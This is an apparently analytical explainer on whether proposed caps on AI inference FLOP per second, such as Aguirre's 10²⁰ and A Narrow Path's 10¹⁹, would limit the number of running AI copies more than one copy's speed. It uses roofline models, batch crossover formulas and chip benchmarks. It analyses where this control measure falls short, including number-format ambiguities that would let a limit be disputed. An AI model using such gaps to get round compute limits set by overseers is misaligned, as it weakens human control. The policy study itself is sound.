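# Why a cap on inference FLOP per second limits how many AI copies run more than how fast one copy runs

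## What would a cap on inference FLOP per second restrict?

Several proposals for keeping artificial intelligence under human control would limit how fast AI systems may do arithmetic while they run. The limit is set in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that neural networks use. The cap applies to inference, which is running a finished model, and not to training, the long computation that produces the model. Most of the systems at issue are language models, which write text one fragment at a time. A group of chips usually writes many texts at once, and each text in progress, such as one conversation or one software agent's reasoning, is called a stream.

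A cap on inference FLOP per second could make each running copy of an AI think and act more slowly, or it could reduce how many copies run at once. The claim under test is that a tightening cap would reduce the number of copies long before it slowed any one copy. Generating one copy's output puts a heavy load on a chip's memory but a very light one on its arithmetic units, so a limit on arithmetic restricts one copy much less than it restricts a thousand. If the claim holds, the cap would do little to limit the speed of an individual AI but would limit the size of an AI workforce fairly well.

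### The proposals and their figures

The best-known proposal is *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre. He is a physicist and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that people could not control it. One of his four measures is a pair of hard limits on computation, whose stated purpose is to keep AI from becoming too powerful and from operating too quickly. The first allows at most 10²⁷ FLOP in total to go into any model's output, including training. The second allows at most 10²⁰ FLOP/s while the model runs. Both are starting values that authorities could adjust.

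Aguirre would have companies report any model that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which he equates with about 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was common in data centres when he wrote. His cap would then correspond to roughly 100,000 H100s. He puts the reporting level at only about 100 of the newer B200 chips, so the cap would correspond to about 10,000 B200s. Clusters of fast-connected chips above the reporting level would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing. He would prohibit operation above the cap until an international agreement raised it.

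In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that sets out the limits, Aguirre's one reason for them is that inspectors can measure and verify total computation, though it is a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk. This is a reason to regulate computation, but it does not explain the choice of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which the chapter does not derive. He concedes that the tool is blunt, that faster hardware will bring ever smaller clusters under the rule, and that better algorithms may require lower limits. He also lists a "speed limit", which would stop a model from running faster than a set rate, among the functions that security features on chips could provide. He suggests that restricting which chips may connect to each other could be enough to enforce it.

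Speed matters to Aguirre because he thinks people cannot direct what they cannot keep up with. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, an earlier title for the same argument, uses the example of running a company. A chief executive cannot follow everything that goes on, but with the right staff can still grasp the big picture and make decisions. Aguirre doubts the chief executive could stay in control if everyone else worked at one hundred times the chief executive's speed. His later essay, "Control Inversion", is based on the same worry. Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, identifies the basis of the essay's argument as a mismatch between humans and superintelligence in speed, complexity and depth of thought. A cap might restrict the number of AI copies or their speed, and in the company example the chief executive can manage a large workforce but probably not a much faster one.

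The cap's number is more settled than what the cap would count. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre defines the "inference compute rate" as the computation that goes into the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a model that runs steadily, he approximates this by the total speed of the cluster. If a cluster serves 10,000 unrelated conversations, the definition assigns each conversation about one ten-thousandth of the arithmetic, while the approximation assigns each the whole cluster's speed. In the main text he also writes of limiting the inference of one AI system made up of connected networks and other software, which suggests that cooperating agents would count together. It is also unclear whether a cluster's "speed" means the arithmetic it does or the most it could do, which affects how tightly the cap limits a single stream.

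Few other proposals contain such a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four set compute thresholds, but only two prohibit computing above a given rate. These are Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and co-authors to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. *A Narrow Path* sets its ceiling at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of Aguirre's, and requires licensing from 10¹⁷. *How to Catch a GPU* lists both ceilings as limits on processing speed without separating inference from training, so the lower one may be meant for training as much as for inference.

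By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and co-authors, sets no limit on the rate of inference. It mainly prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than recent near-frontier models had needed when it was written. A similar treaty article, If Anyone Builds It's *Chip Use Verification*, would let an international agency restrict the FLOP/s or the memory bandwidth of chips. The restriction is meant to help inspectors tell permitted inference from prohibited training, not to slow AI systems down, although on the claim under test, memory bandwidth sets the speed of a stream.

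### How a language model writes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has fixed. During inference, the weights sit in memory next to the chip's arithmetic units, and the chip has to fetch them before using them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can fetch per second. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the chip passes the latest token through all the model's layers in sequence and chooses the next one.

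The arithmetic in such a pass is easy to estimate. The weights form large tables, or matrices. For each token, the chip multiplies every weight by one incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, so each weight takes two operations. *Performance of Transmormers*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides by Krishnamurthy and Lin, gives the total as 2 × N × K × M operations for N tokens and a table of K by M weights. A model with P parameters therefore needs about 2P FLOP per token. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, needs about 14 billion. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them P counts only the active ones. Comparing the new token with earlier ones adds some arithmetic, which is small while the text is short.

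Within one stream, the model runs its passes in order, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next pass. The layers within a pass also run in order, since each works on the output of the layer before. More chips can shorten a pass by dividing its work, but in ordinary operation the next pass can't begin until the current one has produced its token.

When a user submits a long document, the chip can process all its tokens together in one large computation because they are known from the start. Engineers call this phase prefill. In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token per pass (Krishnamurthy and Lin call this autoregression). During both phases, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer. Later tokens need these again, so servers store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Each stream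 has its own cache, which the chip reads at every decode step. For Llama 2 7B, a text of 4,096 tokens leaves a cache of about 2 GB.

Each stream has its own cache, but all streams use the same weights, so a server can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to the latest token of ten conversations before fetching the next block. This is called batching, and the batch size is the number of streams that advance together in one pass. With continuous batching, which Krishnamurthy and Lin trace to a 2022 system named Orca, a new request takes the place of each one that ends, so streams do not have to start or finish together. Memory capacity limits the batch size. Krishnamurthy and Lin's example chip, Nvidia's A10, has 24 GB of memory. The weights of Llama 2 7B fill 14 GB at two bytes per weight, which leaves room for about five streams with full 4,096-token caches, or many more short ones.

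### One stream's speed and everyone's throughput

People often conflate two measures of speed when they call AI "fast." Single-stream speed is the number of tokens per second that one stream receives. It determines how long a person waits for an answer, or how many steps an agent completes in an hour. Total throughput is the number of tokens per second summed over all streams.

The A10 reads memory at 600 GB per second, so fetching 14 GB of weights takes about 23 milliseconds. At its peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, it could do the arithmetic for one token in roughly a tenth of a millisecond, so fetching the weights limits how fast one stream can run. If each stream is a conversation of about 200 tokens, whose cache adds 0.1 GB of reading to each pass, the chip's upper limits are as follows (a real server would fall somewhat short of them).

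| Streams in the batch | Time per pass | Tokens per second, one stream | Tokens per second, total | Arithmetic done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 ms | 43 | 43 | 0.6 trillion FLOP/s |
| 5 | 24.2 ms | 41 | 207 | 2.9 trillion FLOP/s |
| 10 | 25.0 ms | 40 | 400 | 5.6 trillion FLOP/s |

Going from one conversation to ten multiplies total throughput by more than nine and slows each user by about three tokens per second. The arithmetic done per second rises in proportion to total throughput. If a regulator limited this chip to 2.9 trillion FLOP/s of arithmetic actually done, the operator could run five conversations at full speed or keep all ten at about 21 tokens per second each. A single conversation would slow only if the limit fell below 0.6 trillion FLOP/s, about half a percent of the chip's peak.

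The same relation holds at any scale. If B streams each receive v tokens per second from a model with P active parameters, the arithmetic rate during decode is approximately

F = 2 × P × B × v

A cap on F limits the product of B and v. It does not by itself say which of the two has to give.

Aguirre's cap can go into this formula, with one correction to his figures. *Close the Gates* estimates that matching the speed of human text processing takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, based on a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for OpenAI's GPT-4 and a human pace of about seven tokens per second. By the two-FLOP rule, 560 trillion FLOP per token would mean 280 trillion active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which he uses as a cross-check, has 405 billion and needs about 0.8 trillion FLOP per token. A slip from "giga" to "tera" would explain the gap, although he may have meant the rated speed of the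 hardware that serves a stream, which is far higher than the FLOP/s the stream uses.

The conclusion holds with either figure. A worker from his company story, at one hundred times the human pace, would write about 700 tokens per second. By his figure, that takes 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so a cap of 10²⁰ would allow about 250 such workers. By the two-FLOP rule, with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, it takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the cap would allow some 175,000. Even the stricter cap of 10¹⁹ that Miotti and co-authors propose would allow 25 workers by the first figure and 17,500 by the second. As long as a regulator counts only the arithmetic done, neither cap would keep a single worker from reaching 700 tokens per second, but memory speed could, because the machine would have to fetch 405 billion weights 700 times a second.

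## Why does a single stream leave most of a chip's arithmetic idle?

If each weight takes up one byte, the worker in the last example would need to read about 284 TB per second from memory, as much as 85 H100s can read combined. Its arithmetic would use less than a third of what a single H100 can do. The two loads differ so much because a model writing one token at a time uses each weight only once per token.

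### The roofline model

The standard tool for comparing the two loads comes from *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009). Samuel Williams wanted to know how well IBM's forthcoming Cell processor would run scientific programs. According to Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts*, he could get neither the chip nor a simulator, so he worked out upper limits on its performance.

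The model treats a chip as two machines that work at the same time. One does arithmetic, at no more than the chip's peak FLOP/s, and the other reads memory, at no more than its bandwidth. Which of them holds a program back depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs per byte it reads:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

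Suppose a chip reads 1 TB per second and has a peak of 100 trillion FLOP/s, and a program does 10 FLOP on every byte. Memory then delivers only enough data for 10 trillion FLOP/s, so nine-tenths of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle. At 100 FLOP per byte, memory delivers just enough data to use all of it. Engineers call this ratio the ridge point, and it equals the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. On a graph of attainable speed against FLOP per byte, speed rises up to the ridge point and is flat beyond it.

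The H100 reads 3.35 TB per second from memory. Its peak arithmetic rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists figures twice as high, which apply only when half of a model's weights are zeros that the chip can skip, so estimates like those in the blog post *How fast can an LLM go?* halve them. Dividing the peak rate by the memory bandwidth gives a ridge point of about 591 FLOP per byte in 8-bit arithmetic and about 295 in 16-bit. Janapa Reddi (2026) also gives the 16-bit figure in *MLSYS·IM*, a paper on a Harvard program of the same name that estimates the performance of machine-learning systems from data sheets and a few equations.

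Some programs do need that much arithmetic per byte. Janapa Reddi models ResNet-50, an image classifier, on an H100. Classifying one image at a time takes 73 FLOP per byte, and classifying 256 together takes 771, because the chip fetches the weights once and applies them to all the images. Prefill also applies each weight to many tokens at once, which is why Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, class it as limited by arithmetic. They also note that on an older generation of chips, fetching 64 bits from external memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a floating-point operation took only a few. Chip designers can add arithmetic far more easily than they can add the bandwidth to supply it with data.

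### One stream on one chip

Decoding a single stream takes two FLOP per weight, so its arithmetic intensity is 2 FLOP per byte with 8-bit weights and 1 with 16-bit weights. An H100's ridge points at those precisions are 591 and 295 FLOP per byte.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, written at the research group Epoch AI, states the same limit as a time. He starts with the simplest case, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) on a single chip, with texts short enough for the KV cache not to matter. Let P be the number of parameters, w the bytes per parameter, M the memory bandwidth and C the peak FLOP/s. For one stream,

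time per token = the larger of (w × P / M) and (2 × P / C)

The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. On the chips in this section reading takes far longer, so the stream's speed v is M / (w × P). Putting this speed into the earlier relation F = 2 × P × B × v, with a batch size B of one, gives the arithmetic rate:

F = 2 × M / w

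The formula doesn't include the model's size because a bigger model needs more arithmetic for each token but also takes the chip proportionally longer to read. A chip serving one stream therefore does the same number of FLOP per second whatever model it runs. For the A10 in the earlier example, the formula gives 0.6 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the table there.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 8-bit weights, which fills 70 GB of the H100's 80 GB of memory. Reading the weights takes 20.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion FLOP, which the chip could finish in 0.07 milliseconds. One stream therefore gets about 48 tokens per second, and the chip averages 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.34% of its peak. The arithmetic rate could fall almost 300-fold before this stream slowed down. (The same ratio is, roughly, the number of streams it would take to keep the arithmetic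 units busy.)

Other models and number formats give the following upper limits for one stream on one H100:

| Model and weight format | Weights to read | Tokens per second | Arithmetic done | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16-bit | 16 GB | 209 | 3.4 trillion FLOP/s | 0.34% |
| 8 billion parameters, 8-bit | 8 GB | 419 | 6.7 trillion FLOP/s | 0.34% |
| 70 billion parameters, 8-bit | 70 GB | 48 | 6.7 trillion FLOP/s | 0.34% |
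| 70 billion parameters, 4-bit | 35 GB | 96 | 13.4 trillion FLOP/s | 1.4% |

Going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights doubles the stream's speed and its arithmetic rate, but it also doubles the chip's peak, so the share of the peak that the stream uses stays the same. The peak in the last row is 989 trillion FLOP/s, on the assumption that the software unpacks the 4-bit weights into 16-bit numbers before multiplying. Compressing the weights to 4 bits therefore brings a single stream closer to the arithmetic limit, but still leaves more than 98% of the chip's arithmetic unused.

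These rates are far below the proposed caps. If a regulator counted only the arithmetic done, Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow about 15 million H100s to run at once, each serving a single stream at 6.7 trillion FLOP/s. That is about 150 times as many H100s as he equates with the cap.

The derivation assumes that the chip reads weights and computes at the same time. If it could not overlap the two at all, computing at the H100's full speed would add only 0.07 milliseconds per token to the 20.9 spent reading weights. If a rule made the arithmetic units ten times slower, the 70-billion-parameter stream would lose about 3% of its speed, and at a hundred times slower it would lose a quarter. The 300-fold margin for slower arithmetic units is therefore a best case. A limit on average FLOP/s would slow the stream only if it were below about 6.7 trillion, which is the stream's average with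 or without overlap.

### Measurements on four chips

The formula also assumes that software can read memory at the speed listed on the data sheet. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested this on four Nvidia chips, from the small L4, which reads 300 GB per second, to the H100, which reads 3,350. Chen ran three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 16-bit weights, one stream at a time, on texts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. For each combination of chip, model and text length, Chen processed the text, ran five warm-up passes, timed the next thirty and kept the median. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory on the L4, leaving 44.

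Each measured time can be compared with a theoretical minimum, which is the bytes of weights and KV cache divided by the chip's rated bandwidth. The results below are for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B with a text of 2,048 tokens. The last column is calculated using the two-FLOP rule, which gives about 15 billion FLOP per token for this model.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Floor | Measured time per token | Share of bandwidth reached | Arithmetic done |
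|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% | 0.24 trillion FLOP/s |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% | 0.62 trillion FLOP/s |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% | 0.63 trillion FLOP/s |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% | 0.90 trillion FLOP/s |

The formula works fairly well for the L4 and badly for the H100, which has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but ran the stream only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 was barely faster than the L40S despite having more than twice the bandwidth. The other models and text lengths followed the same pattern. The median share of bandwidth reached was 69% on the L4, 52% on the L40S, and 26 to 28% on the A100 and H100.

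Chen blames the time the H100 spends waiting for instructions. One pass through Qwen consists of roughly 280 small programs, which the host computer's CPU has to launch on the chip. A launch takes about as long on a fast chip as on a slow one, so launches take up a small share of a 60-millisecond pass but a substantial share of a 15-millisecond one. The roofline model doesn't account for launch time.

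CUDA Graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software, can be used to test this explanation. It records the whole sequence of launches once and then replays it with a single command, without changing the small programs being launched. If launches were limiting the H100's speed, the replay should speed it up and do almost nothing for the L4. Chen decided in advance that a speed-up below about 1.15 times on the H100, or above about 1.15 times on the L4, would count against the explanation. Over ten fresh sessions on the H100, the average time per token fell from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.26 times (95% confidence interval 1.253 to 1.267). On the L4 the speed-up was 1.03 times.

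The test supports launch overhead as part of the cause, but not Chen's conclusion that it is the binding constraint on the H100. The gap between 14.83 milliseconds and the floor of 4.6 is about 10 milliseconds, and the replay removed 3 of them. The other 7 have no clear explanation. Even with CUDA Graphs, the H100 reached less than 40% of the speed that its memory should allow. One of the preprint's diagrams assigns about 11 milliseconds of each pass to launches, but if that were right, the replay should have removed far more than 3.

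Another of Chen's comparisons suggests that slow arithmetic does not account for those 7 milliseconds, which is the possibility that matters most for a cap. When four streams shared the H100 instead of one, the arithmetic quadrupled, but the time per pass rose only from 11.78 to 14.75 milliseconds. If arithmetic had filled the unexplained time, three more streams would have added over 20 milliseconds, not 3. The increase is still larger than the roofline model predicts, since reading three more caches should take about 0.1 milliseconds and the extra arithmetic, at full speed, less than 0.05. Each stream evidently adds about a millisecond beyond that, which could include inefficient arithmetic. The four-stream figures come from a single session for each text length, so they are less reliable than the ten-session result.

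Chen's L4 measurements test the memory explanation more directly, because compressing the weights leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. Qwen took 62.3 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights and 17.4 with weights compressed to about 4 bits, using the software package ExLlamaV2. The chip had about 3.8 times fewer bytes of weights to read and ran 3.6 times faster, close to what the formula predicts for a chip that spends most of its time reading memory. Two other packages that also use 4-bit weights gained much less, at 45.2 and 59.4 milliseconds. Chen attributes the difference to how well each package's code suits the L4, so the speedup from compression also depends on the software.

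The exact figures should be treated with caution because the study is a preprint by one author, on one company's chips, at one cloud provider. Chen claims nothing for larger models, other makers' chips or Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The host blocked the Nvidia tool that reads a chip's counters, so the bandwidth shares are calculated from the size of the model and the time per token, not measured. Times on the H100 also varied between sets of runs. The 17.0 milliseconds in the table comes from the main set, but ten later sessions averaged 14.8, which would put the H100 at about 31% of its bandwidth instead of 27%. An earlier draft reported a speed-up of 1.72 times from CUDA Graphs because of one unusually slow session, and the preprint's appendix lists different failed runs from its main text. These problems are too small to change the finding that the H100 runs far slower in this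 software than its memory bandwidth allows.

### How much arithmetic real streams use

The shortfall leaves even more arithmetic idle than the formula predicts. A token needs the same 15 billion FLOP however long the chip takes, so any time lost to launches or other delays lowers the average rate. At its memory floor, an H100 running Qwen would do about 3.3 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1/300 of its 16-bit peak, as the formula predicts. In Chen's main measurement it averaged 0.9 trillion, or about 1/1,100 of the peak.

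The measured 0.09% is a poor basis for setting a cap, because it comes from one set of software and operators can improve theirs. Chen used a fairly plain setup and notes that vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, two widely used programs for serving language models, already use CUDA Graphs. As the software improves, a stream gets closer to its memory floor and its arithmetic rate rises towards the formula's figure. For a chip of this kind in ordinary decode with 8-bit or 16-bit weights, 0.34% of peak is therefore a sensible upper estimate.

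Larger models seem to come somewhat closer to the floor. Janapa Reddi considers Llama 2 70B in 16-bit weights, which needs two H100s to hold it. Reading its 140 GB of weights at their combined bandwidth takes 20.9 milliseconds, the same as for the 8-bit model on one chip. Published tests of vLLM that he cites found 40 to 50 milliseconds per token, about twice the floor. At 45 milliseconds, the two chips together would do about 3 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.16% of their combined peak. The comparisons in *How fast can an LLM go?* suggest a similar loss with many users at once, when most real systems reached 20 to 50% of the performance that the data sheets would allow.

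### Faster memory or faster arithmetic

Janapa Reddi's program can also estimate which hardware upgrade would speed up a stream. It raises one figure on the chip's data sheet by 10% and recalculates the time per token. For Llama 3 8B on an A100, 10% more memory bandwidth cut the estimated time by 8.8%, while 10% more peak FLOP/s made no difference.

The zero follows from the roofline equations. The program takes the larger of the reading time and the arithmetic time, so the arithmetic time doesn't affect the answer while it is the smaller of the two. The result therefore illustrates the model and does not test it. The case that matters for a cap is a decrease in the chip's peak FLOP/s, and the program would also predict no change if it fell by 10%, or by much more, as long as arithmetic took no longer than reading. The 8.8% for bandwidth is slightly below the 9.1% expected if reading were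 the only limit, presumably because the program adds a small fixed time for launches.

Chen timed nearly the same case, Llama 3.1 8B on an A100, and the measurements suggest that faster memory would help less than the program predicts. Each token took 19.3 milliseconds, while reading the weights from memory takes at least 8.0. If reading accounts for only those 8 milliseconds, 10% more bandwidth would shorten the total by less than 4%. Moving to an H100, which has 64% more memory bandwidth and a much higher arithmetic peak, cut the time per token by only 17%, to 16.1 milliseconds. The two chips differ in too many ways to show how much of that gain came from memory, but the H100's far greater arithmetic capacity clearly did little for a single stream.

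## At what batch size does arithmetic become the limit on current accelerators?

A single stream with 8-bit weights uses about one three-hundredth of an H100's arithmetic capacity, so arithmetic should become the limit at a batch size of roughly 300. Until then, an operator can add streams without slowing the ones already running, but after that each new stream leaves less arithmetic for the others. A cap on FLOP/s lowers this threshold and slows a single stream only once the threshold has fallen to one.

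### The crossover formula

Erdil's simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short texts, needs one change to cover a batch. The chip still reads the weights once per pass, but it repeats the arithmetic for every stream. With B streams,

time per pass = the larger of (w × P / M) and (2 × P × B / C)

As before, P is the number of parameters, w the bytes per parameter, M the memory bandwidth and C the peak FLOP/s. The reading time on the left is the same for any batch size, while the arithmetic time on the right grows with every stream. The two are equal at the crossover batch size, B*:

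B* = (w × C) / (2 × M)

The number of parameters cancels out because reading and arithmetic both grow in proportion to it, so the crossover depends on the chip and the number format. C / M is the ridge point, so with 8-bit weights, where w is 1, the crossover is half the ridge point. For the H100, that is 591 / 2, or about 295 streams.

The table shows the formula's results for a model with 8 billion parameters and 8-bit weights on one H100. All the figures are upper limits.

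| Streams in the batch | Time per pass | Tokens per second, one stream | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 ms | 419 | 419 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 2.4 ms | 419 | 41,900 | 34% |
| 295 | 2.4 ms | 419 | 123,500 | almost 100% |
| 590 | 4.8 ms | 210 | 123,700 | 100% |
| 1,180 | 9.5 ms | 105 | 123,700 | 100% |

Up to 295 streams, each runs at full speed and total throughput rises in proportion to the batch. Past that point, throughput stays at about 123,700 tokens per second, the chip's peak FLOP per second divided by the 16 billion FLOP each token needs. The streams then share a fixed total, so doubling the batch halves the speed of each.

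Erdil uses the same equations to calculate the chip time per token. Below the crossover, a larger batch reduces chip time per token without slowing any user. Above it, chip time per token stops falling and users only wait longer. An operator with 590 requests should therefore run 295 on each of two chips instead of 590 on one, since chip time per token is the same and every user gets twice the speed. An operator with fewer than 295 can only run as many as it has. In this simple model, a commercial server with plenty of demand has no reason to run at any batch size other than the crossover.

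Splitting one copy of a model across several chips doesn't change the total number of streams at which arithmetic becomes the limit. Erdil's equation for this case divides both the reading time and the arithmetic time by the number of chips, so the two are still equal at the same B*. For eight H100s jointly running a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, the crossover is 295 streams in total, or about 37 per chip. Each stream can run much faster, though, because reading the weights takes 2.6 milliseconds instead of 20.9. If the chips also spend about 1.2 milliseconds exchanging results, Erdil's rough estimate for an 80-layer model, a stream could reach about 265 tokens per second instead of 48.

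The formula ignores KV caches, which are large at these batch sizes. With 295 conversations of 200 tokens each on Llama 2 7B, each pass would read nearly 30 GB of caches in addition to 7 GB of 8-bit weights. The formula also assumes that every stream uses every weight, which is not true of mixture-of-experts models. The figures below are for dense models and very short texts.

### Accelerators in late 2026

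Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, tabulate ridge points for most of the chips in wide use. They argue for a rival product, the HTX-301 from the Taiwanese company Skymizer, and thank Skymizer's chief executive for help with its specifications and prices. Their case for the HTX-301 is that ordinary accelerators have far too much arithmetic for their memory, so the ridge points need checking.

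Yuan and Long's 591 for the H100 agrees with the Nvidia data-sheet figures used earlier. For Google's seventh-generation TPU, also called Ironwood, they divide 4,614 trillion FLOP/s by 7.37 TB per second to get 626. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists 42.5 quintillion FLOP/s for a group of 9,216 of these chips, or 4,611 trillion each, which confirms their arithmetic figure but not their bandwidth figure. For the H200, the B200 and AMD's MI300X, they give only the ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and arithmetic to memory capacity. Multiplying the second ratio by a chip's capacity gives its arithmetic rate, and dividing that rate by the first ratio gives its bandwidth. The results are plausible. For example, the H200 comes out with the same arithmetic rate as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth. This shows that their numbers are consistent with one another, which is weaker evidence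 than a match with the makers' documents.

Only one of their comparisons favours their product, and they label it openly. They compare a ridge point of 36 for the HTX-301 in 16-bit arithmetic with 591 for the H100 in 8-bit. In 16-bit, the H100's ridge point would be 295, so the gap is about eightfold instead of sixteenfold.

The table adds the newest chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. Peak rates are for 8-bit numbers and exclude the doubling that makers claim for models with many zeros.

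| Chip | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Ridge point, FLOP per byte | Crossover batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | 295 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 1,980 | 4.8 | 412 | 206 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | 7.7 | 584 | 292 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 72-chip rack | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | 456 |
| Nvidia Rubin, eight-chip board | 16,250 | 16.25 | 1,000 | 500 |
| AMD MI300X | about 2,600 | 5.3 | 493 | 247 |
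| AMD MI355X | about 5,000 | 8.0 | 628 | 314 |
| AMD MI455X | 20,100 | 23.3 | 863 | 431 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 4,614 | 7.37 | 626 | 313 |
| Google TPU 8t | about 6,300 | 6.5 | 965 | 483 |
| Google TPU 8i | about 5,050 | 8.6 | 587 | 294 |

The table leaves out the accelerators that Amazon and Microsoft design for their own data centres. It also leaves out chips that keep all their memory on the processor, which have far lower ridge points.

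Rubin is the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, to which the B200 belongs, and Nvidia describes the 72-chip version as in full production. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), Nvidia's product page listed a bandwidth of 22 TB per second until early September 2026, when the company lowered it to 19.2 without an announcement. This moved the crossover from 398 streams to 456, only because slower memory takes more streams to keep the same arithmetic units busy. It also lowered the maximum speed of a single user's stream to 87% of what it was. The eight-chip board lost more bandwidth, and TechRadar reports new totals for the whole board of 130 TB per second and 130 quadrillion 8-bit FLOP/s, or 1,000 FLOP per byte.

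AMD gives 23 July 2026 as the launch date of the MI455X and expected volume deployments of Helios, the 72-chip MI455X rack, in the second half of the year. The MI355X figures come from AMD's white paper on the newer design, which lists the MI355X's memory bandwidth as 8 TB per second and the MI455X's peak 8-bit arithmetic rate as four times the MI355X's.

Google's eighth-generation TPUs are the TPU 8t, mainly for training, and the TPU 8i, for serving finished models. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) reports that both should be running later in 2026. It lists peak arithmetic rates only for 4-bit, so the table assumes that the 8-bit peaks are half as high, as they are on Rubin and the MI455X. (Using 4-bit weights and 4-bit arithmetic gives the same crossovers.) The 8i has less arithmetic and more bandwidth than the 8t, so it crosses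 over at a batch size of 294, about the same as an H100, compared with 483 for the 8t. Google Cloud has also announced a TPU 8i Max with twice the arithmetic and twice the bandwidth of the 8i, which would run each stream up to twice as fast and cross over at the same batch size.

On these chips the crossover lies between about 200 and 500 streams. It has tended to rise because makers have added arithmetic faster than bandwidth. Rubin has 8.8 times the H100's 8-bit arithmetic but only 5.7 times its bandwidth. As a result, a single stream uses 0.22% of Rubin's peak arithmetic, compared with 0.34% of the H100's.

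### Which number format to count

Yuan and Long say an H100 needs 148 users to reach its arithmetic limit, half the figure in the table. They assume that operators store weights in 4 bits and the chip unpacks them to 8 bits before multiplying. Each pass then reads half as many bytes but does the same arithmetic, so w falls from 1 to 0.5 and the crossover halves. The assumption is reasonable, since operators often compress weights this way. It also works against the paper's argument, because the H100 then needs fewer users to reach its arithmetic limit.

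Two separate choices are involved, the format in which the weights sit in memory and the format in which the chip multiplies them. The first sets w and the second sets C. They give the following crossovers on three chips:

| Weights stored as | Arithmetic in | H100 | Rubin, 72-chip rack | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 295 | 208 | 215 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 295 | 456 | 431 |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | 148 | 228 | 216 |
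| 4-bit | 16-bit | 74 | 52 | 54 |

On the H100, the crossover is the same in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, just as a single stream's share of peak was. On the newer chips, the two formats differ. Rubin's 8-bit peak is more than four times its 16-bit peak, so a model reaches the arithmetic limit at 208 streams in 16-bit format and at 456 in 8-bit. With 4-bit weights and true 4-bit arithmetic, which Rubin and the MI455X both support, the crossover is roughly the same as in 8-bit.

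Figures on the same data sheet can differ by more than that. In June 2026 Nvidia listed 17,500 trillion operations per second for Rubin on 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 250 trillion on 8-bit integers. A server whose software multiplied integers would reach its arithmetic limit at six or seven streams. Nvidia's most prominent figure for Rubin, 50 quadrillion FLOP/s, is for 4-bit inference and includes the gain from skipping zeros. Without that gain the figure is 35 quadrillion, and using the higher one would raise the crossover from 456 streams to 651.

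These conventions already affect the proposals. Aguirre's figure of 1,000 H100s for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s fits the H100's 16-bit peak. But his figure of 100 B200s for the same total implies 10 quadrillion FLOP/s per chip, which is over four times the B200's 16-bit peak of about 2.25 quadrillion and more than twice its 8-bit peak. At 16-bit precision, his reporting level would be about 440 B200s. If a regulator wrote a cap without naming a number format, operators could dispute the limit by a similar margin.

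### A check against an A100

He, Mao and colleagues (2025) designed new hardware that does some of its arithmetic inside the memory, but their paper, *PAPI*, also offers a way to test the formula. They analysed OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on an A100 that they rate at 312 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s and 1,935 GB per second of memory bandwidth. With 16-bit weights, the formula puts the crossover at a batch size of 161.

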